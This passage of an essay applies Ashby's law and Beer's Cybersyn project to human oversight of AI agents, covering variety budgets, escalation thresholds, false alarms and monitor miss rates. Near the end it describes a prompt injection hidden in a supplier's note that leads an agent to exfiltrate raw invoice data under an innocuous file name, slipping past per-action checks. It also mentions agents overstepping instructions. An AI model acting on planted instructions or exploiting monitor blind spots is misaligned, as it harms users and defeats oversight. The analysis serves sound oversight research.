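The operations room became the best-known part of the project. Seven chairs faced a ring of screens, and large knobs let people call up any of 1,200 pictures. The menu showed at most thirty titles at once, the most the designers found people could use effectively, so Beer chose five knobs, whose 32 combinations could select any of them. The pictures came from slide projectors rather than computers, and, as Shalizi notes from Medina's later book, graphic designers drew every chart by hand.

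Accounts differ over how much of the economy the system covered. Beer wrote that by late 1972 it included about 400 enterprises and some 70% of the "socio-industrial economy". Medina consulted project notes that put coverage at 26.7% of the nationalised industries, or just over 100 enterprises, by May 1973. Beer may have been counting every firm the telex network could reach, while the notes may cover only those sending figures for analysis. The smaller number is the relevant one for judging exception reporting.

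The data were also late. Beer's early reports described control in real time, but firms could send figures only once a day, and a single mainframe processed them all. Processing delays on the team's first machine exceeded 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy one. Shalizi, drawing on Medina's book, concludes that results still came back too slowly to catch problems before they became serious. This gave busy factory managers little reason to keep sending figures. Yet the same network improved ordinary economic statistics by letting officials produce a daily national report from figures a few days old, where they had previously waited about six months.

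The timed escalation largely disappeared in practice. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team, recalled that his office ran the figures each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the enterprises' managers. In the later account that Shalizi cites, staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and the project's director at the same time. In both accounts, the enterprise lost the time it was meant to have to solve a problem before its superiors knew.

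Cybersyn's main success came during a crisis it was not designed for. In October 1972, a strike by truck owners threatened to halt the country. Flores set up an emergency centre that handled about 2,000 telex messages a day, and an official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. As far as Shalizi can tell, this effort made no use of Cyberstride or the operations room. It bought the government time, but Allende settled the strike by bringing military officers into the cabinet. Fast communication had helped more than the selection of exceptions, since it allowed officials to find and redirect trucks they could not otherwise have used. Beer similarly wrote that instant communication brought large gains and that the filtering could be "relatively crude".

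### Measuring variety in an organisation

Ashby's law compares quantities, so anyone who uses it to design an organisation should be able to say how much variety the organisation faces and how much it has. But Ashby recognised that both amounts depend on which differences the observer counts.

An example from Schwaninger and Ott shows how large this effect can be. They describe a catering business by five features, such as its products and sales channels, with four options for each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible designs, or 10 bits of variety. They then divide some features more finely and add others, for a total of eleven. This raises the number of designs to 4¹¹, about 4.2 million, or 22 bits. Although the business is the same, a manager might have enough variety for the first description and far too little for the second.

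Many discussions avoid the difficulty of measuring variety by not measuring it. In the river example, Schwaninger and Ott write that the factory's variety falls from near infinity to about one, but these figures only illustrate the idea. Cybersyn's indicators didn't measure variety either. They tracked production and absenteeism, so they could not show whether the managers had enough responses for the problems they faced.

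A defender can reply that a designer often needs only a comparison. If the caterer settles on one option for each of four features, the number of designs falls by a factor of 256, however many other features there are. The observer's purpose also limits what is worth counting. A plant manager who would respond in the same way to two kinds of breakdown can treat them as one. With a fixed description, a designer can therefore tell that one arrangement leaves a manager with less to handle than another, but not whether the better arrangement is good enough. To find that out, someone has to observe how often managers meet trouble they can't handle.

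### Trouble that no indicator covers

A filter can detect exceptions only in the figures it receives. Cybersyn's designers chose to monitor production, but Chile's worst problems included inflation, shortages in the shops and political conflict. Medina argues that the engineers were trying to model a changing economy with only some of the variables they needed to understand it.

Beer described a failure of this kind in his own project. The team planned to announce Cybersyn in February 1973, but a British newspaper revealed it on 7 January under the headline "Chile run by computer". Beer urged the government to respond with a full public presentation, but it did nothing. He called the leak an algedonic signal that people had ignored, partly because they had too much else to do. The project also had no means of handling such signals outside its monitoring of industry, and Beer wrote that "we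 had not got that far".

False figures would cause similar trouble. Shalizi points out that a factory might conceal a problem, or exaggerate one to get easier targets. The factories supplied the data that could trigger an alarm about them, so a manager who hid a problem by reporting normal output would look the same as one who had no problem.

One remedy is to monitor broad symptoms as well as specific faults. Absenteeism can rise because of a pay dispute, an epidemic or a bus strike, and an alarm on absenteeism could catch all of these without anyone having listed them. It would still miss any problem that did not affect attendance, and it would go off only after the trouble had begun.

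Beer also proposed a more open channel, in which people watching a political broadcast would turn a dial between satisfaction and disquiet, and everyone, including the politicians, would see the total. Unlike people answering an opinion poll, they could express unhappiness about anything, not just the subjects a questioner had chosen. In a trial with ten dials and about fifteen people, the participants soon learned to manipulate the result, and plotted to throw the lecturer off by alternating praise and complaint. They were friends having fun, so the trial is weak evidence of how a nation would behave, but it suggests that an alarm anyone can raise for any reason is easy to misuse and hard to interpret.

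### Whose purposes the alarms serve

The philosopher Werner Ulrich made the best-known political criticism of Cybersyn in 1981. As Pickering reports it, Ulrich distinguished a purposive system, which serves ends set by someone else, from a purposeful one, which can deliberate about its own ends. He classed Beer's model as purposive. The model has no goal of its own beyond adapting and surviving, so in practice the people at the top set the goals, and the units below are free only in how they meet them. Ulrich concluded that Beer's concept of autonomy "one-sidedly" served the government.

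Ulrich also objected to automatic escalation. In a less automated organisation, managers learn from experience which problems to pass on, and can sometimes protect the people below them from vindictive superiors. A timed alarm removes that discretion. Pickering adds that a management interested only in profit might treat repeated alarms as a reason to close a plant rather than to help it.

Beer's defenders reply that his model does more than send orders downwards. System 4 may propose a plan that System 3 rejects because it would overload one of the divisions, and the two then revise it until both accept it. Pickering thinks Beer's critics missed this feature. Defenders also point out that Beer was working for an elected government, and that workers' committees were meant to help choose the indicators and recovery times. Each level was to receive reports designed for its own work, with details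 from below only when an alarm had been passed up to it.

The events in Chile support the critics more than they support these answers. Engineers often ignored the workers or condescended to them, as Beer acknowledged, and most workers never learned that the system existed. One member of the project complained that managers accepted it only as a tool for "more effective traditional management". According to Beer, some of Allende's opponents sent word that they would keep Cybersyn but drop the worker participation. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

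Pickering concedes that people in power could easily end the give-and-take between levels and keep the information. The lost recovery period is a small example. A plant's freedom to solve its own problems depended on staff in Santiago waiting long enough before telling their superiors, and nothing in the equipment made them wait.

### Does the model improve results?

In April 1973, Beer judged that Cybersyn had met its technical aims and might yet influence management, that its benefit to ordinary people was uncertain, and that it would probably fail to produce a new system of government. The coup came five months later, and Chile never completely implemented the project. Medina considers it impossible to say what the finished system would have achieved. Her later book, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), tells the project's history.

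The late data and premature alerts came before the coup, so it does not explain all of the system's problems. More time or better equipment might have fixed the delays. Shalizi remarks that the same software would now run on a phone, so every factory manager could have it. Managers would still need suitable indicators, honestly reported figures and the means to act on a warning.

Beer also used the model as a consultant to steelmakers, banks, hospitals and governments. In a 1989 list of this work, which Pickering reproduces, he did not claim to have brought about massive change. Much of the work was quick diagnosis. Beer said that an experienced practitioner could often find a factory's main problems in a day or two, and that its managers would recognise them as true. But managers can also accept a wrong diagnosis, or one that a consultant with a different theory would have made. Beer and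 his followers wrote the published case studies that Pickering mentions, including Beer's sixty-page account of nine years with a life assurance company. Such accounts can show in detail how the model works, but not how the same organisation would have fared without it.

The idea of viability makes the model even harder to test. Some very old organisations, such as the Catholic Church, have survived without using Beer's model. He therefore held that organisations can be more or less viable, and that the model describes how they really work, regardless of what their organisation charts show. If every survivor must already have the five systems in some form, and every failure must have lacked one, then no record of survival could count against the model. A useful test would have to identify a missing function in advance and predict the trouble its absence would cause. Until someone does this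 across many organisations, the model is best treated as a checklist that may help a designer notice a missing channel.

### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies brought Beer's ideas to a new audience in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which uses them to explain why large organisations make decisions for which nobody seems responsible. In what Davies calls an accountability sink, an organisation hands a class of decisions over to a set of rules. The staff who deal with the people affected cannot depart from the rules, and those who wrote the rules never hear from the people affected.

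In one of Davies's examples, the airline KLM killed 440 squirrels in a shredder at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions whose writers had probably never imagined such a shipment. Although almost anyone would call the case exceptional, it did not count as an exception because the rules already covered it, so nobody with the power to choose differently had to look at it.

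In Beer's terms, the organisation lacked an algedonic channel, so the distress its procedure caused could not reach the people in charge. The procedure could therefore run smoothly while producing results that none of them would have defended.

Fixed rules stop officials from favouring their friends or giving way to whoever complains most loudly, and they spare staff from justifying every refusal. An organisation can keep these advantages without letting every clerk break the rules, as long as complaints about bad results reach someone who can change the rules.

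A reviewer who may only check an AI agent's proposed action against a written policy is in much the same position as the airport staff. If the policy permits something harmful, the reviewer can correctly approve it, and the people who wrote the policy may never find out. When the harm comes to light, the organisation may blame the reviewer, who then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". Or it may point out that everyone followed the policy, in which case nobody answers for the decision.

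## What the law implies for people overseeing AI

An AI agent can take more kinds of action than its reviewer has ways to respond, and a fleet of agents acts faster than anyone can read. Some writers conclude from Ashby's law that people cannot oversee such systems without help from machines. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) makes a strong form of this argument. It proposes a scheme for governing AI agents in large companies, with one of four layers devoted to the people who supervise them. The paper argues that the variety of agents' behaviour multiplies with the number of agents, the tools they can use and their freedom to act, while the variety of human thought stays fixed. It concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

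Ashby's law compares a regulator's responses with the disturbances that need different responses, and most of what an agent does is not a disturbance. The law alone therefore cannot prove that human reviewers fail, and finding out requires observing them at work. CASE cites the report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) for this use of the law. Janssen makes a much weaker claim, that a one-off audit cannot be the only check on a fleet that keeps choosing new paths, and calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

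### Intrinsic, effective and temporal variety

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what an overseer can lack. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and lists four requirements: sufficient variety; the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; and subordinates whose goals fit well enough with the overseer's.

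Intrinsic variety is what a system can do, and effective variety is what it will do in operation. A heating system may have enough power for a blizzard, but the house will still get cold if the owner has capped the output to save fuel. Chin and colleagues apply Ashby's law to effective variety. They use "temporal variety" to mean how often a system can sense and respond. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will fail to keep the house warm, however strong the heater is.

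A reviewer who can approve or refuse each permission prompt has an intrinsic variety of one bit per prompt. If the reviewer approves 99% of them, the entropy of the answers is 0.08 bits per prompt. The reviewing may still be good, because 99% of the prompts may deserve approval. But it is worrying if the approval rate stays the same when the share of dangerous prompts rises.

Effective variety also falls when reviewers stop telling cases apart. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the software developers it studied judged an agent's work by its plan, took test results as a sign of correct code, and mostly skimmed. It presents these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They are safe only to the extent that the plan and the tests reflect what matters. A reviewer who relies on tests will respond the same way to two pieces of code that pass them,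 even if one contains a security hole.

An overseer who has every response needed can still fail for lack of time. Chin and colleagues give the example of a company that can handle one freedom of information request but misses the legal deadline when a thousand arrive together. AI systems make such surges more likely. In the courts, for instance, faking evidence has become easy, while checking it still takes a lot of work. A reviewer can therefore lose control because the surroundings have changed, even if their skills and screen have not.

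### An inequality that every overseer satisfies

CASE turns the argument into two conditions that an organisation is supposed to meet. The first is:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A given O)

H(A) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating, and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. H(A given O) is the remaining uncertainty about the agent's behaviour once we know how the overseer responded.

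The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, the amount that one variable reveals about the other. It is the same in both directions, so H(A) − H(A given O) = H(O) − H(O given A). Since H(O given A) cannot be negative, the right-hand side cannot exceed H(O). The condition therefore holds for every possible overseer, including one who does nothing.

A small example shows how little it can tell us. Suppose an agent brings a reviewer four equally likely kinds of case, each with a different right answer. The four answers stand in a circle, and the outcome depends on how many places the reviewer's answer is from the right one. All figures are in bits:

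| Reviewer | H(O) | H(A) − H(A given O) | Uncertainty left in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Same answer every time | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Answers at random | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always one place off | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All four reviewers pass because the second column of figures never exceeds the first. Ashby's law concerns the last column, outcomes, which CASE leaves out. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies cybernetics to the design of agents, includes outcomes, as Ashby did. The outcome term distinguishes the reviewer who is always right from the two who ignore the case, but not from the one who is always one place off, whose outcomes never vary but are always wrong.

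Perhaps CASE uses H(A given O) to stand for the variation that an organisation is willing to tolerate. If it were replaced with an allowance fixed beforehand, the condition would be a real test, because an overseer could fail it. But the condition would still require a response to every difference in the agent's behaviour, whether or not the difference mattered.

Control theory offers a limit that does say something. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared a closed-loop controller, which looks at a system before acting on it, with an open-loop controller, which acts without looking. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) writes their result as:

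ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The two ΔH terms are the largest reductions in the system's entropy that each kind of controller can achieve with a single action. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller. According to *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, each bit the controller gathers about the state lets it reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information.

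In the example above, giving the same answer every time removes no uncertainty, so the reviewer must gather two bits of information to remove two bits of uncertainty. But if some response had the same result in every case, the open-loop term alone could remove all the uncertainty, and the reviewer would need no information. The limit also applies only to a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak", because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. Adding up the bits over an agent's long run therefore does not give a proven limit on what an overseer can achieve.

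### Human variety times gain

The second CASE condition is:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

Here V is variety and G is the "engineered gain" an organisation gets from measures such as triaging cases automatically, summarising them and sending only exceptions to people. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. Telukunta and colleagues want organisations to treat any shortfall as a "hard deployment blocker", like an unmet load requirement for a building.

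CASE asks assessors for "variety budget calculations" but doesn't specify a unit for them, as a load requirement does when it is given in tonnes. Without an agreed unit, an assessor can't check the calculations the way an engineer checks a load. CASE says the entropy of agent behaviour is hard to estimate precisely in a working system, but that operating data should give an approximation.

Whether a reviewer's tools are sufficient can depend on the unit used for V. For example, a reviewer might have four responses and an agent 1,024 possible actions. If V is a number of possibilities, 4 × G has to reach 1,024, so the tools need a gain of 256. If V is in bits, 2 × G has to reach 10, so a gain of 5 is enough. Tools with a gain of 20 would be sufficient with V in bits but not with V as a number of possibilities. The result also changes with how finely someone describes the agent's actions, just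 as the caterer in Schwaninger and Ott's example gained 12 bits of variety from a more detailed description.

The combined variety of independent agents multiplies when counted in states but adds when measured in bits. A hundred such agents with 16 possible actions each have 16¹⁰⁰ joint states, more than any group of people could match one by one. That is 400 bits, or four per agent. If the agents really are independent, reviewers can take their cases one at a time, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

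Actions that are harmless separately can do harm together. Janssen describes one agent that is allowed to read confidential papers about a company takeover and another that is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Each action is within the rules, but the firm has a serious problem if information from the papers reaches the traders. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, so if a firm has to consider every pair, its work grows much faster than the number of agents. It can avoid much of this work by blocking the channels between most pairs.

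The gain is also flawed as a measure of safety because the inequality doesn't account for which cases the filter keeps. A filter that discarded 99 of every 100 cases at random would cut the reviewer's load as much as one that kept the right case each time.

The evidence that accompanies CASE does not test either condition. The study classified 62 incidents involving AI agents by the kinds of control that had failed, but it did not calculate the variety of the people or the agents in any of them. Oversight was involved in 69% of the incidents but was the primary failure in only two, partly because the rules assigned each incident to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. The oversight category also covered human overseers who lacked authority, which is a different problem from lacking variety.

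One of the framework's warnings still holds, and it doesn't depend on any measure of variety. A company that makes agents easier to deploy will soon have more of them, while its capacity for oversight may stay the same. If the number of agents doubles, each agent produces as many exceptions as before, and the number of reviewers doesn't change, each reviewer gets twice as many cases.

### Which differences need an answer

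A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without commanding each sheep. Chin and colleagues use this example to show that someone can be in control without controlling every part. The shepherd can ignore most differences in how the sheep arrange themselves, because those differences don't affect whether the flock reaches the field.

Much of the variety in an agent's behaviour causes no disturbance. If a coding agent can write a function in 1,000 acceptable ways, its choice among them may contain about 10 bits of variety, but a reviewer does not need to predict the choice or even tell the versions apart. H(A), the entropy of the agent's actions, is therefore much larger than the variety an overseer has to match.

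Several real disturbances can also call for the same response. Suppose a fleet can develop 1,000 different faults, all equally likely. Restoring a backup fixes 600 of them, revoking an agent's access fixes 300, and referring the fault to the affected system's owner fixes the other 100. The reviewer then needs only three responses. Choosing among them takes an average of about 1.3 bits of information per fault, while identifying the exact fault would take about 10.

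This grouping relaxes the law's requirement in the same way as the repeated outcomes in Ashby's tables. The reviewer has fewer distinctions to make, but they may still be hard. Telling whether a fault belongs to the 600 or the 300 may take years of experience, even though the answer carries little more than one bit of information. The groups can also change. A new version of the agent may produce a fault that none of the three responses fixes, and the reviewer may not recognise it as new.

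Stopping an agent is the most widely applicable response because it works the same way whatever the agent was about to do. An agent can also stop itself. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave agents an explicit option to quit a task and tested 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios, measuring both safety and helpfulness. Instructions on when to quit made the agents substantially safer. This one added action helped across many hazards, as the relaxed version of the law allows, but the agents still had to recognise when to use it.

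### What stopping costs

A reviewer can stop an agent with one command, but the agent must carry out several operations to comply. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that automatically generates safety tests for agents, requires a safely paused agent to stop making changes, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. The agent fails the test if it acknowledges the order but carries on, or if it lets a queued change go through. The reviewer's single command works only because the agent's builders have already dealt with these details.

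Even a clean halt may leave things in an unsafe state. Chin and colleagues mention a driver who feels the back wheels slide on a bend and brakes hard to regain control, which can send the car into a spin. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one, and a robotaxi that stops in traffic blocks the road. California's lawmakers recognised the problem in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and all the derivatives they controlled. The bill included a caveat about critical infrastructure, where a sudden shutdown could itself cause harm.

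A stop can also come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions or operate in unforeseen situations. For example, halting an agent after it has sent a confidential file doesn't undo that disclosure, though it prevents further ones.

Holding one action can also delay everything that depends on it, and a crude system may delay everything else as well. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that such a bottleneck gives organisations a reason to narrow the scope of oversight. It proposes that the software trace which planned actions depend on the held one and let the others continue. Each stop then delays less work, but the system needs additional information about how actions depend on each other. If it misses a dependency, it may continue with work that should have waited.

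Finally, stopping an agent only postpones a decision, because someone still has to choose whether it should finish the job, undo it or try another way. The pause helps a reviewer who is short of time, but it will not help one who doesn't understand the case unless they use it to find someone who does. If every doubtful case ends in a stop and nobody can resolve the doubts, the whole fleet will gradually stop working.

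### A budget in bits

Suppose a fleet of agents makes 10,000 decisions an hour and one in 1,000 needs help. Each of these ten exceptions has 16 possible answers, all equally likely to be the right one. The oversight system, meaning the filter and the reviewer together, has to find the exceptions and then answer them:

- Finding: 10,000 × [0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999)] ≈ 114 bits an hour
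- Answering: 10 × log₂ 16 = 40 bits an hour

A reviewer who makes one four-way choice every four minutes makes 15 an hour. Each choice supplies at most two bits, so a reviewer working alone can supply at most 30 of the 154 bits required each hour. If the filter finds every exception and raises no false alarms, it supplies 114 bits, or 74% of the total.

The reviewer still falls short by 10 bits an hour. Each case needs a 16-way answer, which takes two four-way choices, so the reviewer can settle seven or eight cases an hour while ten arrive. After an eight-hour shift, 20 cases are left over. A second reviewer would raise the supply to 60 bits an hour, which is more than enough on average, so the remaining failure is managerial, at least in this example.

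Reducing the number of different responses needed helps as much as adding staff. If four responses could adequately handle all 16 kinds of exception, the ten cases would need 20 bits an hour and one reviewer could keep up. If stopping the agent were acceptable in every case, choosing a response would need no bits, and the filter could stop the agent without consulting anyone.

False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose the filter catches all ten exceptions but flags 200 decisions. The reviewer then has to find the ten among the 200, which takes another 57 bits an hour. Adding the 40 bits for answering brings the total to 97 bits an hour, more than three times what one reviewer supplies.

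These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Each decision is equally likely to need help, whatever happened to the others. If a single fault caused all ten exceptions, one answer might settle them, and 4 bits could replace 40.
- The 16 answers are equally likely, and only one is acceptable in each case. If some were more common than others, the reviewer would need fewer bits.
- The reviewer uses all four options equally often and never makes a mistake. Anything else lowers the 30 bits.
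- Cases arrive at a steady rate. If ten came in the same minute, a lone reviewer would need 80 minutes to clear them.
- One answer does not change the decisions that follow. In a long task it often will.

The budget measures the information in a reviewer's answer, not the effort of reaching it. Choosing among 16 answers counts as four bits whether the reviewer reads one line or the 7,230-word log from the trivia question that Passi and Singh describe. Neither the budget nor Ashby's law measures harm.

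A worse filter can make the reviewer's workload look more manageable. If the filter missed half the exceptions, only five an hour would reach the reviewer, and answering them would take 20 bits. The reviewer would have capacity to spare, but the other five exceptions each hour would go ahead without review.

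## Deciding which actions to escalate

Most filters score each proposed action for how risky it looks, then compare the score with a threshold. Actions that score below the threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person. The best threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

### Scores and thresholds

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built a filter of this kind for coding agents. Written rules score the clear cases, and a language model gives the rest a score from 0 to 100. Turan tested it on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages, which looks alarming but is harmless, or running a destructive command hidden in an encoded string.

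The filter escalated 26% of the safe actions at a threshold of 35 and 88% at a threshold of 10. To catch every dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly every safe one. A stronger model did only slightly better.

To choose among these settings, Turan put a cost on each result, in arbitrary units:

| Correct label | Cost of letting it through | Cost of escalating it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
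| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Suppose an action is either safe or should be blocked, and p is the probability that it should be blocked. Letting it through has an expected loss of 50p, while escalating it has a loss of 1 either way, so escalating has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 2%. Few of Turan's hard cases had a p below 2%, and the policy with the lowest expected loss was to escalate almost everything. Turan notes that this result depends on the 50-to-1 ratio of the losses. At 5 to 1, letting an action through would have the lower expected loss even if p were 19%.

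### Chow's rule and learning to defer

This reasoning is much older than AI agents. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a doubtful input. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same idea to language models. An agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below:

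1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that escalating must cost more than a correct decision and less than a wrong one. Otherwise the agent should always escalate or never escalate.

The filter only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. But high stakes raise the threshold to a level where estimates are hardest to check. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 99.9%, and an operator would need thousands of cases with known outcomes to check whether the filter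 can distinguish 99.5% from 99.95%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. An operator might similarly use one threshold for deletions and another for outgoing messages.

Chow's rule also assumes that whoever receives the case will get it right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. Research on "learning to defer" drops this assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), one model makes predictions while another, the rejector, chooses whether the model or a human expert should handle each case, and the expert's mistakes count as a cost too. If the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as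 likely to be right as the model, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets out. With a charge for that time, an agent should escalate when:

P(person is right) − P(agent is right) > cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error

Suppose an error costs $50 and a review costs $1. A review is then worthwhile only if the reviewer is more than 2 percentage points more likely to be right than the agent. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should escalate to a reviewer who is 95% likely to be right, but not to one who is 91% likely. If the agent and the reviewer are each 60% likely to be right, a review takes time and does not reduce errors on average, so the agent's uncertainty alone does not justify escalation.

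To learn this rule from experience, a filter needs records of what reviewers decided and whether they were right, but these records are scarce for rare harms. Reviewers' time is also limited. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a separate penalty for an error in each case and accounts for limits on experts' workloads. An operator with time for 50 reviews a day should use them on the cases where review prevents the most harm, which may not be the cases where the agent is least certain.

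### Why most flags are false alarms

A filter with low error rates can still send its reviewer mostly harmless cases. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The filter raises a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones, the rates that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives for a classifier that replaces most permission prompts. Each day it flags:

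- 99,990 × 0.4% ≈ 400 harmless actions
- 10 × 83% ≈ 8 dangerous actions

Only about 2% of the flags are real, because there are nearly 10,000 harmless actions for every dangerous one. Catching more of the dangerous actions hardly raises this share, whereas cutting false alarms raises it a lot:

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
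|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 17% | 400 | 8.3 | 2.0% |
| 0.4% | 0% | 400 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 0.2% | 17% | 200 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 0.0083% | 17% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 50% |

The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logged a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector flagged all 20 and one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be. People often overlook this because they consider how accurate a test is but forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received so many false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, but did not test this.

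A filter can still be useful when only 2% of the actions it flags are dangerous. In this example, a flagged action is about 200 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. With Turan's costs, reviewing the flags roughly breaks even. Reading 408 flags costs 408 units, and a reviewer who judges them all correctly prevents about 415 units of harm. If the reviewer wrongly approved one dangerous action in five, the review would cost more than it saved.

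Some experimental evidence also supports selecting cases. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a study of covert misbehaviour by agents in which escalating selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having people oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Jarmak warns that this gain may not hold at other thresholds, and advises operators to convert error rates into expected numbers of cases. A 1% false-alarm rate, for example, produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

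The 17% miss rate is uncertain because Anthropic measured it on only 52 real examples of agents overstepping their instructions, which means about nine misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A simpler filter would escalate every irreversible action. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions on its public API were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, 800 of the 100,000 daily actions would go to a person, about twice as many as the classifier flags. The rule is easy to understand, but it escalates every routine email and misses harm that could have been reversed if someone had noticed it in time.

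### Disagreement about what is risky

These calculations treat every action as either dangerous or harmless, but people may disagree about which is which. Turan had three AI personas label the 125 actions: a cautious one, a pragmatic one and one concerned with strict compliance. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71 on a similar measure for pairs, but the pragmatic persona scored only 0.42 and 0.47 with the other two.

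A filter's miss rate means little unless the reader knows who labelled the cases. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, leaving 38 to escalate, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe, leaving 80. A filter that escalated exactly the pragmatic persona's 38 would have no misses by that persona's labels, but it would miss at least 42 of the cautious persona's 80.

AI personas with assigned attitudes can't show how much real reviewers would disagree, and people would probably agree more on ordinary cases than on Turan's hard ones. But the result shows how strongly labels can depend on a rater's tolerance for risk. Collecting more labels won't settle such disagreements, because two people who know all the facts can still differ over how much risk to accept. Someone with authority over the system has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can choose a threshold or measure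 the filter against it.

### Unforeseen trouble and confident errors

Even with agreed labels, some dangerous actions have no feature that a filter can detect. Axelsson distinguished policy detection, which flags behaviour ruled out in advance, from anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual. Broadening a policy's rules to catch unforeseen variations also produces more false alarms.

An anomaly detector may catch new kinds of problems, but it also flags harmless events that are merely new, such as a company's first order in a foreign currency. It depends on a sound model of normal behaviour, so if an agent has made the same harmful mistake since its first day, the detector may classify that mistake as normal.

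A filter that relies on the agent's confidence will miss errors the agent makes with high confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking or a lender would approve a loan. The models then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model's choices implied that it overestimated its accuracy. A test or a second model might still expose a confident error, as long as it does not rely on the same mistaken assumption.

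### Harm that no single action reveals

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. A filter that checks only this last step would find nothing wrong, because the user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to use the email tool and the file name looks ordinary.

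Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because someone can recognize it only by relating the action to earlier ones. Their monitor tracks where each file's contents came from. A new file inherits the history of every file that went into it, so report.csv counts as raw invoice data whatever its name. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of one agent's runs with unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. It also blocks actions with an incomplete history. The monitor can block harmless actions, because a file can inherit a confidential history without containing anything confidential.

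Reviewers also need to know what led up to a request. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or refuse agents' requests. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw its exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. A screen that brought the relevant steps together reduced this to 24.2%, though the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance.

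A complete history of one organisation's agents may still not be enough to decide which actions to escalate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Suppose two shops use pricing agents that may each raise a price by up to 2% a day in response to the other. If both raise prices by the full 2% every day, prices rise by 81% in 30 days, though neither agent exceeds its limit. A monthly limit would slow the rise, but neither shop's records would explain why prices were rising.

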